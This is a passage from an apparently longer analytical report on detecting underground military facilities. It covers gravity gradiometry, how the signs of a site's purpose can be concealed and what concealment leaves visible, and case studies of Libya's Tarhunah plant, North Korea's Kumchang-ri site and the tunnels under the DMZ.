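They had more hope for gradiometers, which measure how gravity changes over a short distance and cancel much of the effect of the vehicle's motion. Gravity gradients are measured in eotvos, and one eotvos is a tenth of a microgal per meter. They calculated that an instrument sensitive to 1 eotvos could detect a tunnel with a 5-meter radius, 45 meters down, from 100 meters above the ground. But the gradient falls with the square of distance, so for the tunnel at 200 meters it would be only about 0.7 eotvos even at ground level.

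Newer gradiometers measure the fall of clouds of very cold atoms. Veryaskin and Tobar (2021), in *Can Traditional Terrestrial Applications of Gravity Gradiometry Rely Upon Quantum Technologies?*, asked skeptically why the method had not displaced older designs three decades after physicists introduced it. A later field test suggests what the technology can do and how much it still has to improve. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer*, drove one in a minivan over a wooded plot behind their institute in Wuhan, China, where they had seen an underground entrance and suspected an air-raid tunnel.

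The readings along a 16-meter line varied by about 414 eotvos and showed two dips instead of one, a pattern that an ordinary gravimeter had missed. The structures were a basement room and a water reservoir, and the team estimated the depth of the water to within a few centimeters. But the roofs were only about half a meter below the surface. Repeated readings at the same points differed by 15 eotvos on average, more than 20 times the signal from a tunnel at 200 meters. A moderate breeze rocked the van enough to interrupt the work.

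Zhang and colleagues identified the structures by asking the building's managers to let them in. An arms inspector might do the same, or at least survey the ground with the owner's permission. An attacker can rarely do either, so most of these instruments are much more useful for verification than for choosing targets.

### Judging what a site is for

In Happer and colleagues' scorecard of methods, gravity measurements and seismic imaging could show a facility's size and shape, but not its purpose. The best clues to function were power use, vibration, and chemical or nuclear traces. The table lists the signs that would help most in distinguishing five kinds of site, along with innocent or less threatening explanations for those signs.

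| Function | Most useful signs | What else might explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Wide portals, occasional heavy trucks, guards, little power or heat | An unfinished or empty tunnel |
| Command post | Antennas, several communication cables, backup generators, more staff than cargo | A civil shelter or telephone exchange |
| Chemical plant | Steady deliveries, large water supply, air scrubbers, waste treatment, chemical residues | A pesticide or drug factory |
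| Enrichment hall | Steady power, high-frequency electrical equipment, uranium traces, purchases of centrifuge parts | Another precision factory, if there is no uranium |
| Reactor | Large and continuous heat output, cooling water, radioactive gases, handling of spent fuel | A power station or metal works, if there is no radioactivity |

A running reactor is the hardest of these to disguise. A reactor of about 30 megawatts, which could make roughly enough plutonium for one bomb a year, would need some 700 liters of cooling water a second if the water left 10°C warmer than it entered. If analysts see no such flow and no other way for the heat to escape, they can be fairly confident that no reactor of that size is operating, although one could still be under construction.

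An enrichment hall is much less conspicuous. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate out the form of uranium useful in bombs, and they use little electricity for what they produce. A centrifuge may turn about 1,000 times a second, and a vibration of that frequency has a wavelength of only about 5 meters in rock. By Happer and colleagues' rule, the vibration would fade within 50 to 150 meters. A sensor on the power line might detect the equipment that converts ordinary current to the high frequency the motors need, but other factories use such converters too.

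A chemical-weapons plant uses many of the same pumps, tanks and ingredients as a civilian chemical plant, which made it hard for American analysts to identify the purpose of the site at Tarhunah in Libya. Storage sites are ambiguous because they may show few signs of use. A tunnel full of missiles, for example, may need little more power than an empty one. The United States came to suspect a nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri in North Korea largely before there was any operation to observe.

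The strongest signs of a site's purpose appear when it starts operating, but by then it may already contain weapons material or dangerous chemicals. This timing is especially difficult for an attacker, who cannot request an inspection and must either risk bombing an empty tunnel or give the owner time to finish while waiting for better evidence.

Human sources can help earlier, because designers and construction workers learn what the rooms are for before anyone installs the machines. Happer and colleagues thought that without such sources or detailed plans, a searcher could hardly learn more than a site's general size, shape and function. *Geophysical Signatures for Underground Structures*, an undated project page from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says that current detection relies on "random tips and human intelligence". The laboratory was studying whether existing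 seismic and gravity data would reveal more together than separately.

The search for North Korean tunnels under the border with South Korea shows how much defectors can help. Between 1974 and 1990, hundreds of South Korean and American personnel found four tunnels, using drilling rigs, seismic sensors and aerial photographs on their own side of the border. Happer and colleagues attribute the discoveries mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. The searchers mostly used their instruments to find a tunnel's exact position after a defector had indicated the area. Defectors also said that North Korea had finished about a dozen tunnels by the 1970s. If they were right, the search found only about a third of them in 16 years, despite full access to the southern side. However, nobody could confirm the defectors' total without finding the remaining tunnels.

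A seller's records can show exactly what equipment it shipped, such as corrosion-resistant pumps or centrifuge motors, while a satellite analyst can only infer the machine from its heat or its power line. Buyers can use front companies and choose equipment with civilian uses, so one order seldom proves much. Several orders that make sense together only in an enrichment plant are much stronger evidence. Even then, the records may not show which site received the equipment, so analysts have to match deliveries to a site by timing, destination or a source's account.

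Purchases also give a searcher a chance to get a device inside the site. Happer and colleagues suggested hiding a navigation device on a tunnel-boring machine to record its route. The record would give far more detail about the site's size and shape than any of the sensors they had reviewed.

### What hiding the signs leaves visible

A state can haul spoil away at night, dump it in a river or old quarry, or use it in roads and concrete, but it still has to move 7,500 truckloads for each kilometer in the earlier example. The trucks wear down the road, and the dumped spoil clouds the river or gradually fills the quarry. An analyst who compares images over several months may notice these changes without seeing a truck. The comparison works much better if the archive includes images from before the digging began, which is why Happer and colleagues recommended collecting them as early as possible.

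An active mine offers better cover, because roads, explosives and heaps of rock are normal there. *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing* (Leith, 2001), a report for the US Geological Survey, examined whether a state could muffle a secret nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. A small test of 1 kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) in hard rock would need a cavity of at least 33,500 cubic meters. Digging it would produce about 5,000 truckloads of broken rock, which would be conspicuous in an empty valley but might pass for routine work at a large mine. Leith noted that the mine's owner could also blame the explosion on mining.

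In thick salt deposits, a crew can avoid spoil heaps by pumping in water and bringing up the dissolved salt as brine. Leith concluded that this would leave few signs on the surface, especially in oil and gas regions, where drilling rigs and pipes are common. But the crew has to dispose of several cubic meters of brine for each cubic meter of cavity, and suitable salt deposits are rare enough for analysts to map and watch. The method is also far better suited to a test chamber, which needs only a borehole, than to a factory, which needs large entrances for people and machines.

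A crew can also dig from inside a building, where the roof hides the portal and the trucks as they load. But the building then seems to draw more traffic and power than its size would explain, and trucks keep hauling rock out of it. The crew must hide the noise separately. The North Koreans masked the vibrations by blasting during nearby artillery practice, which requires a plausible reason to fire the guns.

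False portals and vents work because a searcher doesn't know where the real hall is. Sepp describes mock entrances and antennas, and mock vents with heaters that imitate warm exhaust. A convincing false portal needs a road, some spoil and continuing signs of use, and the heater needs a cable or fuel. The effort may be worthwhile against an attacker, who has to divide a limited number of bombs among all the entrances, but an inspector can walk into a false portal and find the end wall.

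Sepp also suggests covering warm surfaces with insulating blankets or mixing cold air into the exhaust. Mixing lowers the temperature but removes no heat. If the 1-megawatt site's exhaust is diluted until it is only 2°C warmer than the outside air, the flow rises from about 80 to more than 400 cubic meters a second. That requires larger or additional vents, and fans that use still more power.

Hiding a site from one sensor can make it more visible to another. Happer and colleagues noted that a layer of chicken wire on or just under the ground would block electromagnetic imaging of a tunnel. But a searcher who detected that much metal on a bare hillside would have a new reason to look there. Sepp describes a grid of lights that matches the color of the surrounding land. It might deceive a satellite that compares colors, but a sharp black-and-white camera looking from an angle would show the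 lights plainly.

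## Libya's underground plant at Tarhunah

Around 1992, Libya began tunneling into a hillside near Tarhunah, a town about 40 miles (65 kilometers) southeast of Tripoli. American officials believed the tunnels would hold a chemical weapons factory, and in 1996 they threatened to destroy it. Work at the site later stopped, and the United States has never shown publicly what the tunnels were for.

On 18 February 1993, The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had found the Tarhunah site, according to a Reuters article in the Los Angeles Times, *Libya Reportedly Building Another Chemical Weapons Plant* (1993). A month earlier, Libya had failed to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The main dispute began in February 1996, when CIA Director John Deutch accused Libya of building the world's largest underground chemical weapons plant. That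 April, Defense Secretary William Perry said the United States would not let it open. In December 1997, a State Department spokesman told reporters that "construction has ceased". The nonproliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis collected many of the official statements in Arms Control Wonk's *Tarhuna CW Facility* (2007).

### Why Libya dug

Libya's first chemical weapons plant, at Rabta, stood above ground, disguised as a pharmaceutical factory. The Reagan administration exposed it in 1988, and the United States later threatened to attack it. In March 1990 Libya claimed that a fire had destroyed the plant, but satellite photographs showed so little damage that many Western officials suspected a hoax. Sinai (1997) writes in *Libya's Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the exposure severely hampered work at Rabta and that the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, then decided to build a new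 complex underground.

Qaddafi had reason to want both protection and secrecy. American aircraft had bombed Tripoli and Benghazi in 1986, and American intelligence on Rabta covered even the thickness of the walls and the layout of the sewers, according to a newspaper report that Lewis cites. At Tarhunah, rock would hide these details. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons* reports that American officials called the new project "Rabta-II" because it looked like a copy of the first plant.

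Sebha, in Libya's southern desert, was another suspected site for a successor to Rabta. German prosecutors disclosed that Imhausen-Chemie, a German company that helped build Rabta, had also supplied plans for a second plant, reportedly at Sebha. The Los Angeles Times' *Kadafi Building Chemical Warfare Facility, U.S. Says* reported this disclosure in 1991, along with American claims about a new underground complex whose location officials declined to give.

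### How analysts learned about the site

By the end of 1992, the CIA had combined satellite photographs with reports from spies to make a computer model of the plant, according to Time's *Target Gaddafi, Again*. The model showed an underground chamber almost three stories high. Since no satellite could have measured the ceiling height, the CIA must have learned about the interior from people or documents, or inferred it from the design of the plant at Rabta.

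Published descriptions differ on the number of tunnels. Sinai describes three, each 450 feet (137 meters) long, under 100 feet of sandstone and several feet of reinforced concrete. *Libya Chemical Overview*, published by NTI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce threats from weapons of mass destruction, describes two. Sinai also says the facility extended over six square miles, which must refer to the whole site, because his three tunnels would occupy only about 0.04% of that area even if each were 50 feet wide.

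Digging the three tunnels would still have been conspicuous, because at that width and a height of 10 meters they would have produced more than 60,000 cubic meters of solid rock, more than the kilometer of road tunnel in the earlier example. But the entrance lay in a long, narrow valley that was hard for satellites to see into and for aircraft to attack.

Libya had to buy most of its equipment abroad, and those purchases revealed much more. Sinai traces many of the orders to the state-owned Jowfe Corporation, apparently a front company. In early 1994 British authorities found that Jowfe had ordered two chemical production plants from a British group through its Malaysian subsidiary. The order included pinacolyl alcohol, a key ingredient of the nerve agent soman. Jowfe also obtained specifications from an Austrian engineering firm for tunnels 150 meters long, close to the length Sinai gives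 for those at Tarhunah. Libya bought 60-ton boring machines from a German company through a Thai middleman. Its other purchases included Teflon-lined reactors and pipes that could withstand corrosive chemicals.

In August 1996 prosecutors charged three German businessmen with selling Libya, between 1990 and 1993, computerized equipment that it could program to make the nerve agents soman and sarin.

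These purchases are strong evidence that Libya wanted to make nerve agents, and the boring machines and specifications are good evidence that it was digging. The evidence linking the two is weaker. It is largely that the same front company bought both kinds of goods, and Libya could have sent the chemical equipment to Rabta instead.

Human sources helped to make that link. The journalist Darwish reported in The Independent that two Thai construction contractors had said the new plant was at Tarhunah. Rabta had reportedly employed about 1,000 Thais, so Thai contractors were well placed to hear about a successor. Darwish also reported that the German government had confirmed receiving information about a second plant, though this does not mean it knew the information was true.

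### What the public could check

In April 1996 the Pentagon published an artist's drawing of the site based on satellite photographs. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Hints It Would Bomb Libyan Weapons Facility* describes a desert hillside cut into terraces, with three tunnel entrances at its base and low buildings nearby. The accompanying text said building underground "masks its activities and increases its survivability in case of an attack".

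The public had to rely on official assurances about the purpose of the tunnels. Lieutenant General Patrick Hughes, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that there was "clear evidence" of a chemical weapons plant and that he could personally vouch for the intelligence. Estimates of the plant's output varied widely. Pentagon officials spoke of at least 110 tons of blister and nerve agents over three years, the same as Rabta. Sinai reports an expected output of more than 2,500 tons of mustard gas, a blister agent, over 20 times as much even without the nerve agents.

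Libya said the tunnels belonged to the Great Man-Made River, a real and very large project to carry groundwater from the south to the coastal cities. According to the State Department, Libya described the site as a training center for the project's workers. Sinai writes that at other times Libya called Tarhunah a petrochemical complex. Its foreign minister dismissed the American charge as "another lie by U.S. intelligence" but offered to discuss it with any country. In May 1996 Qaddafi told Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, that the American photographs were faked, according to a Reuter report listed in Pike's *Tarhunah chemical weapons facility* (1996).

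The water project was a plausible explanation for tunnels and boring machines, but not for an ingredient of soman. Libya also damaged its case by changing its story. The Americans would not have needed to fake pictures of the tunnels, as Libya alleged, if the tunnels were part of a water project. Lewis later used the Pentagon's drawing to find the site in Google Earth. This rules out the idea that the United States invented the site, but the images do not show what Libya meant to put inside it.

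### The campaign to stop the work

Governments first tried to cut off Libya's suppliers. In a written answer recorded by the UK Parliament (1993), a British defense minister said Britain was working with the Australia Group to prevent supplies from reaching Libya. The group's members coordinate export controls on chemicals and related equipment. The German government ordered the maker of the boring machines to stop providing spare parts. Libya then found parts in China, India and Southeast Asia, according to Sinai.

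In 1996 the United States added public pressure. Perry went to Egypt in April and showed Mubarak what The Irish Times' *US vows to stop chemical weapon plan* called "hard evidence". Explaining the visit in the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1996), Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon said the plant was a regional problem first, and that Washington would try diplomacy and pressure on suppliers before considering force.

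Perry refused to rule out force, and when reporters asked about his earlier statement, he said they could consider it a warning to Libya. Other officials said the 5,000-pound GBU-28 bomb could probably destroy the plant because it could penetrate more than 100 feet of earth or 22 feet of hardened concrete. That was doubtful on the published figures, because the tunnels reportedly lay under 100 feet of sandstone, which is much harder to penetrate than earth, with concrete beneath it.

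Bacon said the plant would probably not operate for at least a year, which left time for diplomacy. But once the plant contained chemical agents, bombing it might spread them over a large area. He said the Pentagon was trying to develop a conventional weapon that would burn the contents and seal the tunnels at the same time.

### Harold Smith's remark and the B61-11

On 23 April 1996, Harold Smith, Perry's assistant for nuclear, chemical and biological programs, told reporters that the United States had no conventional weapon that could destroy the plant. If it wanted to destroy it, he said, the "B-61 will be the nuclear weapon of choice". The Los Angeles Times' *Only A-Bomb Could Destroy Libya Plant, Scientist Says* reported that a conventional alternative had failed both of its tests and might not be ready for more than two years.

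Bacon spent much of that afternoon's briefing on the remark. He called talk of nuclear options premature. When reporters pressed him on whether the United States might still use a nuclear weapon against Tarhunah, he replied only, "We retain the option of protecting our interests." He later said any suggestion of a preemptive nuclear attack on the plant was "just wrong". Perry said he would never recommend using a nuclear weapon against such a target, though the United States might use one in response to a chemical or biological attack.

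The retreat mattered because Libya was a non-nuclear member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had promised not to use nuclear weapons against such states unless they attacked it in alliance with a nuclear power. The Arms Control Association's *Air Force Deploys 'New' Earth Penetrating Warhead* (1997) reports that critics were concerned the new bomb might call this promise into question.

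Smith was referring to the B61-11, an existing bomb modified with a hardened case so that it would burrow into the ground before exploding. *The Birth of a Nuclear Bomb* (2005), by Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs the bomb's history from declassified documents. The table shows its development alongside events at Tarhunah.

| Date | B61-11 | Tarhunah |
|---|---|---|
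| 1992 | An earlier burrowing warhead, the W61, ends in cancellation | Digging begins; the CIA has a model of the plant by the end of the year |
| July 1993 | The program begins | Five months after the first press report |
| July 1995 | Congress approves production | Work continues |
| November 1995 | Smith asks for the first bomb eight months early, by the end of 1996 | Three months before Deutch's charge |
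| April 1996 | Still in development | Smith names it as the weapon for the plant |
| January 1997 | The first bomb enters the stockpile | Reports conflict on whether work has stopped |

The United States started developing the bomb to replace the B53, an enormous and outdated bomb that the military had kept for a few deeply buried Soviet targets, not because of the 1996 dispute. Officials took the new bomb's case design largely from the W61. The dates don't rule out some Libyan influence, since American intelligence already knew about Tarhunah when the program began. Libya may also have contributed to the decision to speed up production. But the Energy Department and one of its laboratories had proposed the faster schedule in October 1995, a month before Smith endorsed it, and the timing alone doesn't show their reasons.

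The B61-11 might not have destroyed the plant as easily as Smith implied. In a 1998 test in Alaska, two unarmed versions penetrated only about 2 to 3 meters into frozen soil, according to the Air Force, though a photograph suggests the depth was perhaps 6 meters. In 2001 the Pentagon told Congress that the bomb could not survive penetration into many types of terrain. It would have relied on the shock from a 400-kiloton explosion, 40 miles from Tripoli, to reach the tunnels.

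### What Libya declared after 2003

In December 2003 Libya renounced its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and agreed to international inspections. The following March, a Libyan colonel delivered 14 cartons of documents on its chemical program to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, according to The Washington Times (2004). Libya declared about 24 tons of mustard gas, more than 3,500 empty bombs, an inactive production plant at Rabta and two storage sites.

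Libya did not declare an underground plant at Tarhunah. Hart and Kile, in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*, write that British and American officials apparently found no such plant there or at Sebha. This is especially hard to reconcile with earlier reporting on Sebha, where Sinai in 1997 described an underground plant as finished since 1992 and cited reports that it had produced sarin.

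Tarhunah's absence from Libya's declaration does not prove that the site was not meant for chemical weapons. Hart and Kile summarize the treaty's definition of a production facility as essentially any facility that had produced chemical weapons since 1946, so an unfinished tunnel with no equipment in it might not have counted. The declaration is also confidential, and Hart and Kile note that some sources say Libya declared three production facilities instead of one.

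The best evidence for the American charge was equipment for a second plant, which Libya had imported but left in packing crates. Donald Mahley, the senior American official in Libya during the disarmament, reported the find. By his account, Libya had meant to use the equipment at Tarhunah to make nerve agents. Lewis notes in Arms Control Wonk that Libya reportedly declared two production lines at Rabta, which may explain the second set of equipment. Mahley did not say when Libya had bought it. The tunnels might also have had a different military use, since Hart and Kile name Tarhunah as one of two centers of Libyan missile assembly and production.

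Mahley's account is more persuasive because he had access to Libyan officials and sites, and it fits the purchases that investigators uncovered in the 1990s. Libya probably intended to make chemical weapons at Tarhunah. But the unopened crates suggest that Hughes was wrong when he told Congress that Libya was already "equipping" the plant and putting it into action. Some reports in 1996 also wrongly supposed that Libya had about 100 tons of chemical weapons to store there. Its declared stock of mustard gas was about a quarter of that.

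The presidential commission that reviewed American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction found similar weaknesses, though it judged the work on Libya mostly a success. In *Case Study: Libya*, a chapter of its 2005 report, it said that few features distinguish a chemical weapons plant in satellite images and that analysts often treated the purchase of equipment as proof that Libya could make it work. Even so, the charge against Tarhunah had become accepted as fact. *Disarming Libya*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service report, included the site in a chemical weapons capability that it called "well known".

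### Which pressure stopped the work?

It is unclear even when the work stopped. In late 1996 the defense analyst Anthony Cordesman said it had stopped, and a Western diplomat in Cairo noted there was little security around the site. Some American analysts suspected Libya was moving equipment at night. In February 1997 Israeli military intelligence sources said work had resumed in late 1996 and Libya was installing production equipment. The crates Mahley described make the Israeli claim doubtful, though Libya could have resumed digging without installing anything.

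Supplier controls have the best-documented effect. Reports in late 1996 attributed the plant's delays to the West's disruption of Libya's purchasing network, an effort that had begun years before Perry's threats. Libya still obtained the boring machines, spare parts and at least some production equipment, so a lack of machinery cannot fully explain why the crates stayed closed. Libya may have lacked a few essential items or the skill to make nerve agents on a large scale. Qaddafi may also have decided that a publicly known plant was no longer worth finishing.

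If Libya decided to stop work at Tarhunah, the threats of force probably contributed. Qaddafi had already closed Rabta under similar pressure, and the apparent halt came within months of Perry's warnings. There is much less reason to credit Smith's nuclear remark, because the Pentagon quickly disowned it and Perry had already threatened the plant. Most likely, supplier controls delayed the project long enough for exposure and the threat of bombing to make it unattractive, though no published Libyan record confirms this.

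Burying the plant at Tarhunah did not stop American analysts from finding it years before it could have produced anything. But the rock hid the interior, so officials had to ask the public to trust evidence they would not publish, and they disagreed openly about whether any conventional bomb could reach the tunnels. Inspectors could have gone inside to see what Libya was building, but Libya did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until February 2004, more than six years after the State Department said construction had stopped.

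## North Korea's underground sites and what intelligence could not settle

American officials never got inside the tunnels at Tarhunah while Libya was digging them, but they did enter one suspected nuclear site in North Korea, at Kumchang-ri in May 1999, and found only empty tunnels. Outsiders know where many of North Korea's thousands of other underground sites are, but they seldom know what those sites contain.

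In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones (1998) wrote that the country's leaders dug because they remembered American bombing in the Korean War. Quinones, who had been the State Department's desk officer for North Korea and had made 13 trips there, wrote that many factories and most military installations were underground and that "there is nothing secret about this". From a helicopter he saw smoke coming out of a mountainside and roads that ran into hills.

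### Counting the sites

*The Largest Underground Sites in North Korea* (Bogle, 2022) puts the number of publicly verified sites at more than 2,500. Bogle, a private researcher who maps the country from commercial satellite images, classes most of them as hardened artillery positions, factories, storage tunnels, air bases or missile bases. The rest include naval bases, command and communications posts, and the nuclear test site at Punggye-ri.

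The sites vary widely in size. The largest underground arms factory, at Kanggye, occupies a hill 1.8 kilometers long and may employ 20,000 people. Twenty-one air bases have underground sections, and at Onchon about 700 meters of runway lie inside a mountain. An artillery position may be little more than a shelter for a few guns.

Bogle also mentions estimates of up to 14,000 sites, without naming their source. He says a figure that high would have to include civilian bomb shelters and covered bunkers that are not really underground. He leaves out shelters beneath apartment buildings because satellites cannot show them. *More Underground Facilities Near Yongbyon*, published by the North Korea website 38 North, describes the network as "scores of underground facilities" and hundreds of smaller tunnel systems. These figures mostly reflect different decisions about what to count. Civilian shelters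 are irrelevant to a study of air bases but matter in a search for hidden warheads, because a warhead would fit in a cellar.

Estimates of size are even less certain. At Sonjesan, a site of unknown purpose, Bogle drew a rectangle through four entrances and got a potential floor area of 95,700 square meters. He also used the spoil heaps to estimate that workers had removed at least 100,000 cubic meters of material. Even if that were all solid rock, removing it would have made room for only 20,000 square meters of floor in halls 5 meters high, about a fifth of the rectangle's area. But North Korean crews often haul spoil away, so the heaps don't rule out the larger figure.

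### The alarm over Kumchang-ri

On 17 August 1998, The New York Times reported that spy satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into a North Korean mountainside. The newspaper said American analysts believed North Korea meant to build a reactor there and a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium for bombs from used reactor fuel. Quinones quotes the newspaper as placing the site 25 miles northeast of Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear center, but Kumchang-ri is northwest of Yongbyon. The newspaper may have gotten the direction wrong or confused Kumchang-ri with Hagap, another large excavation, which is to the northeast.

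A secret reactor would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. Because International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors were watching the frozen plants at Yongbyon, American intelligence had turned to looking for undeclared sites elsewhere. In *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, Froscher (2019), a former CIA analyst giving his own views, calls this search a "fundamentally different and more difficult challenge".

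According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, which uses another spelling of the name, satellites had photographed tunnels and pipelines there as early as 1989. Analysts grew more suspicious when they learned that the military crew working on the site had also built Yongbyon. They thought the dams and the pipeline could supply a reactor with cooling water. *Kumchangni*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cites South Korean reports of a 3,000-volt wire around an artificial lake, a large guard force and an excavation of 400,000 cubic meters, which the reports said could hold a 200-megawatt reactor. That excavation is eight times the volume of the kilometer of road tunnel in the earlier example.

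In October Kim Deog-ryong, an opposition lawmaker in Seoul, went much further, saying that the complex would start working within four to six years and eventually supply plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. He cited the presence of elite engineers, the electric wiring and the dam as evidence.

None of these signs was specific to a reactor. Quinones described thousands of workers who had been tunneling at the mountain resort of Myohyang-san since 1994, leaving huge piles of crushed granite, to build a hall for gifts to North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il. He suspected that someone in the American government had leaked the Kumchang-ri story to change policy toward North Korea, but he offered no proof. He recommended a visit.

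American agencies also disagreed about Kumchang-ri. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency insisted that it was a secret nuclear site, according to the journalist Mike Chinoy, quoted in The World (2016). Froscher writes that not all the other agencies shared this view.

### The price of a visit

North Korea said it used the site to store food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. Negotiators met in December 1998 and again in Geneva in January, when North Korea's Kim Gye Gwan reported "some narrowing of opinion", according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 25 January, 1999* (1999). On 16 March 1999 the two sides agreed to a visit without a cash payment.

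North Korea had learned that a suspicious underground site could bring it aid, though accounts differ on what the United States gave in return for access. Froscher says that North Korea granted access in return for 400,000 tons of food. NTI says that it received 600,000 tons after the visit, through the World Food Program and other organizations, worth about the $300 million it had first demanded. The Arms Control Association reports that the American government maintained its food aid was purely humanitarian, and lists only a pilot project for growing potatoes as the American side of the bargain.

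### What the inspectors found

Fourteen Americans arrived on 18 May and spent 20 to 22 May at the site. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's account of the visit. A local official gave them a tour, and they then went through the tunnels repeatedly on a route they chose. They measured and videotaped every underground area of the main complex. Above ground, they saw unfinished dams, an electrical substation and utility buildings.

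Workers had almost finished digging, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. According to FAS, the American experts concluded that the complex contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. Its size and layout were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, especially the kind at Yongbyon, and it was poorly designed for reprocessing. It could hold such a plant only after "substantial modifications".

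An American team returned in May 2000 and found the empty, unfinished complex unchanged, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

### Why were the tunnels empty?

Froscher regards the episode as a case of mistaken inference. The director of the DIA had told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would continue its weapons program whatever agreements it signed. Froscher thinks this conviction probably influenced how the agency interpreted the site four years later. He argues that people who are sure a secret plant exists are likely to believe they have found it.

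The measurements support him, because a reactor hall has to be a certain size and the crew had almost finished digging without making one. But they do not show what the site was for. North Korea's explanation that it was a food store is also unconvincing, since a food store would hardly need dams and a substation.

It is also possible that the Americans came too early. State Department spokesman James Rubin said on 28 May that construction had not reached the stage at which anyone would expect equipment (*US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999). This would explain the bare rock, but not the wrong dimensions. If the site was an unfinished reactor, the builders must have been planning a large second round of digging.

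North Korea might instead have changed its plans after the newspaper reports. The nine months between the first story and the visit gave it plenty of time to remove machinery or drop a design. Getting rid of an excavated hall would have been much harder. North Korean crews knew how to fill a space with rock, because they had backfilled part of a tunnel under the border with South Korea in the 1970s. But soldiers there recognized the fill and cleared it out, and the team at Kumchang-ri saw no sign of concealment.

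Analysts were probably wrong about a reactor at Kumchang-ri, although the site's real purpose remains unknown. But the DIA was right to doubt North Korea's promises and suspect a secret program. In 2002 American intelligence concluded that North Korea was building a plant to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb, and a North Korean official ambiguously admitted that the program existed.

The visit gave strong evidence against a working reactor, which is too large and hot to overlook from inside. It could not show what the builders had intended, what they might do later or what was happening at other sites. The team saw no concealed rooms, but a survey of the surrounding rock would have been stronger evidence that there were none. NTI's summary that the site was "not a nuclear-related site" therefore goes further than the official conclusions.

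A defector said that the tunnels vented fumes from an underground uranium mill about 30 kilometers away. That is hard to believe, since a mill could vent through a much shorter shaft, and the Americans reported nothing of the kind. When NTI stopped updating its page on the site in April 2026, the page still listed the site's type as "Nuclear-Storage" and its status as "Unknown".

### Searching for tunnels under the Demilitarized Zone

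The Americans knew which mountain to enter at Kumchang-ri. South Korean and American troops had a harder task along the Demilitarized Zone, the strip between the two Koreas, because they had to find narrow tunnels from the ground above. *Tunnel Detection* (Vesecky, Nierenberg and Despain, 1980), an earlier study by the JASON group, describes how the searchers found three of the four tunnels now known.

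A South Korean patrol needed no special instrument to find a North Korean tunnel in November 1974. The soldiers noticed a line of unusual vegetation and then steam rising from the soil. The tunnel was only about half a meter down, and the North Koreans had left so recently that a lunchbox was still warm.

Another site, near Pyonggang, lay 50 to 100 meters down in granite. Soldiers had felt tremors there since November 1973, and photographs and a defector gave a rough location. South Korean scientists then listened for blasting and drilling at several points and triangulated the source. Sound alone would have been little help, because artillery practice, construction and mining caused several thousand explosions near the border every month.

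Even after this work, the search area was 225 meters wide. Engineers planned 69 boreholes across it, each 100 meters deep, and hit the tunnel after drilling 44, when 6,000 liters of drilling fluid suddenly drained away. If the holes were evenly spaced in one row, they were about 3.3 meters apart, and the full row would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of missing the 2.2-meter-wide tunnel. At that spacing, each kilometer of border would need about 300 holes, at thousands of dollars each.

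The tunnelers gave away the remaining tunnel in 1978, apparently by setting off an underground explosion. Searchers then needed three months of digging and drilling to reach it. It was about 60 meters down and ran more than 400 meters into South Korea. Vesecky and colleagues reported that, once finished, it could have let through about a division of troops an hour.

Vesecky and colleagues examined a method that sends seismic or radio waves from one borehole to another to detect the shadow of a tunnel between them. They judged it workable and thought seismic waves would probably perform better because rock absorbs them less. But the granite along the border is full of cracks that weathering has filled with clay. One such crack can reflect up to 90% of the seismic energy that strikes it squarely, and up to 30% of the radio energy, so they expected false alarms to be a serious problem. Surface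 radar would be of little use for finding deep tunnels because wet granite limits its path to about 100 meters.

These were calculations, and the study did not examine actual sensors or background noise. Vesecky and colleagues advised reviewing the local geology carefully before choosing equipment.

### What images show at four places

Private analysts now have far better pictures of North Korea than the public had in 1998. The table separates what they can see at several sites from what they infer.

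| Site | Visible in images | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon, across the river from the reactor | Entrances, with spoil since at least 2002 | A probable link to a road tunnel that serves the nuclear plants; purpose unknown |
| Yongbyon, near Mount Yaksan | Three entrances dug between 2005 and 2010, and an apparent power line | Electrical equipment inside |
| Bungang, the housing district beside Yongbyon | An entrance 10 meters wide, dug in 2004–2006 and blocked by late 2014 | A medium-sized facility; purpose unknown |
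| Hagap | Several entrances, new roads and workers' housing | A main tunnel of about 500 meters; an archive or a nuclear site |
| Sangnam-ni missile base | Headquarters, barracks, shelters and two possible large entrances | The type of missile and two to six launchers |

38 North's *Underground Areas Identified at the Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* reports that the entrances near Yaksan had been camouflaged with vegetation by 2019. The camouflage suggests that the sites matter to North Korea, but an ammunition store would also be worth hiding. Quinones worked a few hundred meters away in 1995 and 1996, where he heard blasting inside the mountain and watched the rock pile up across the river. He concluded that the crews were building shelters for air defense units. He may have been watching work on one of these complexes, but even with his account and years of images, nobody outside North Korea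 can say whether he was right.

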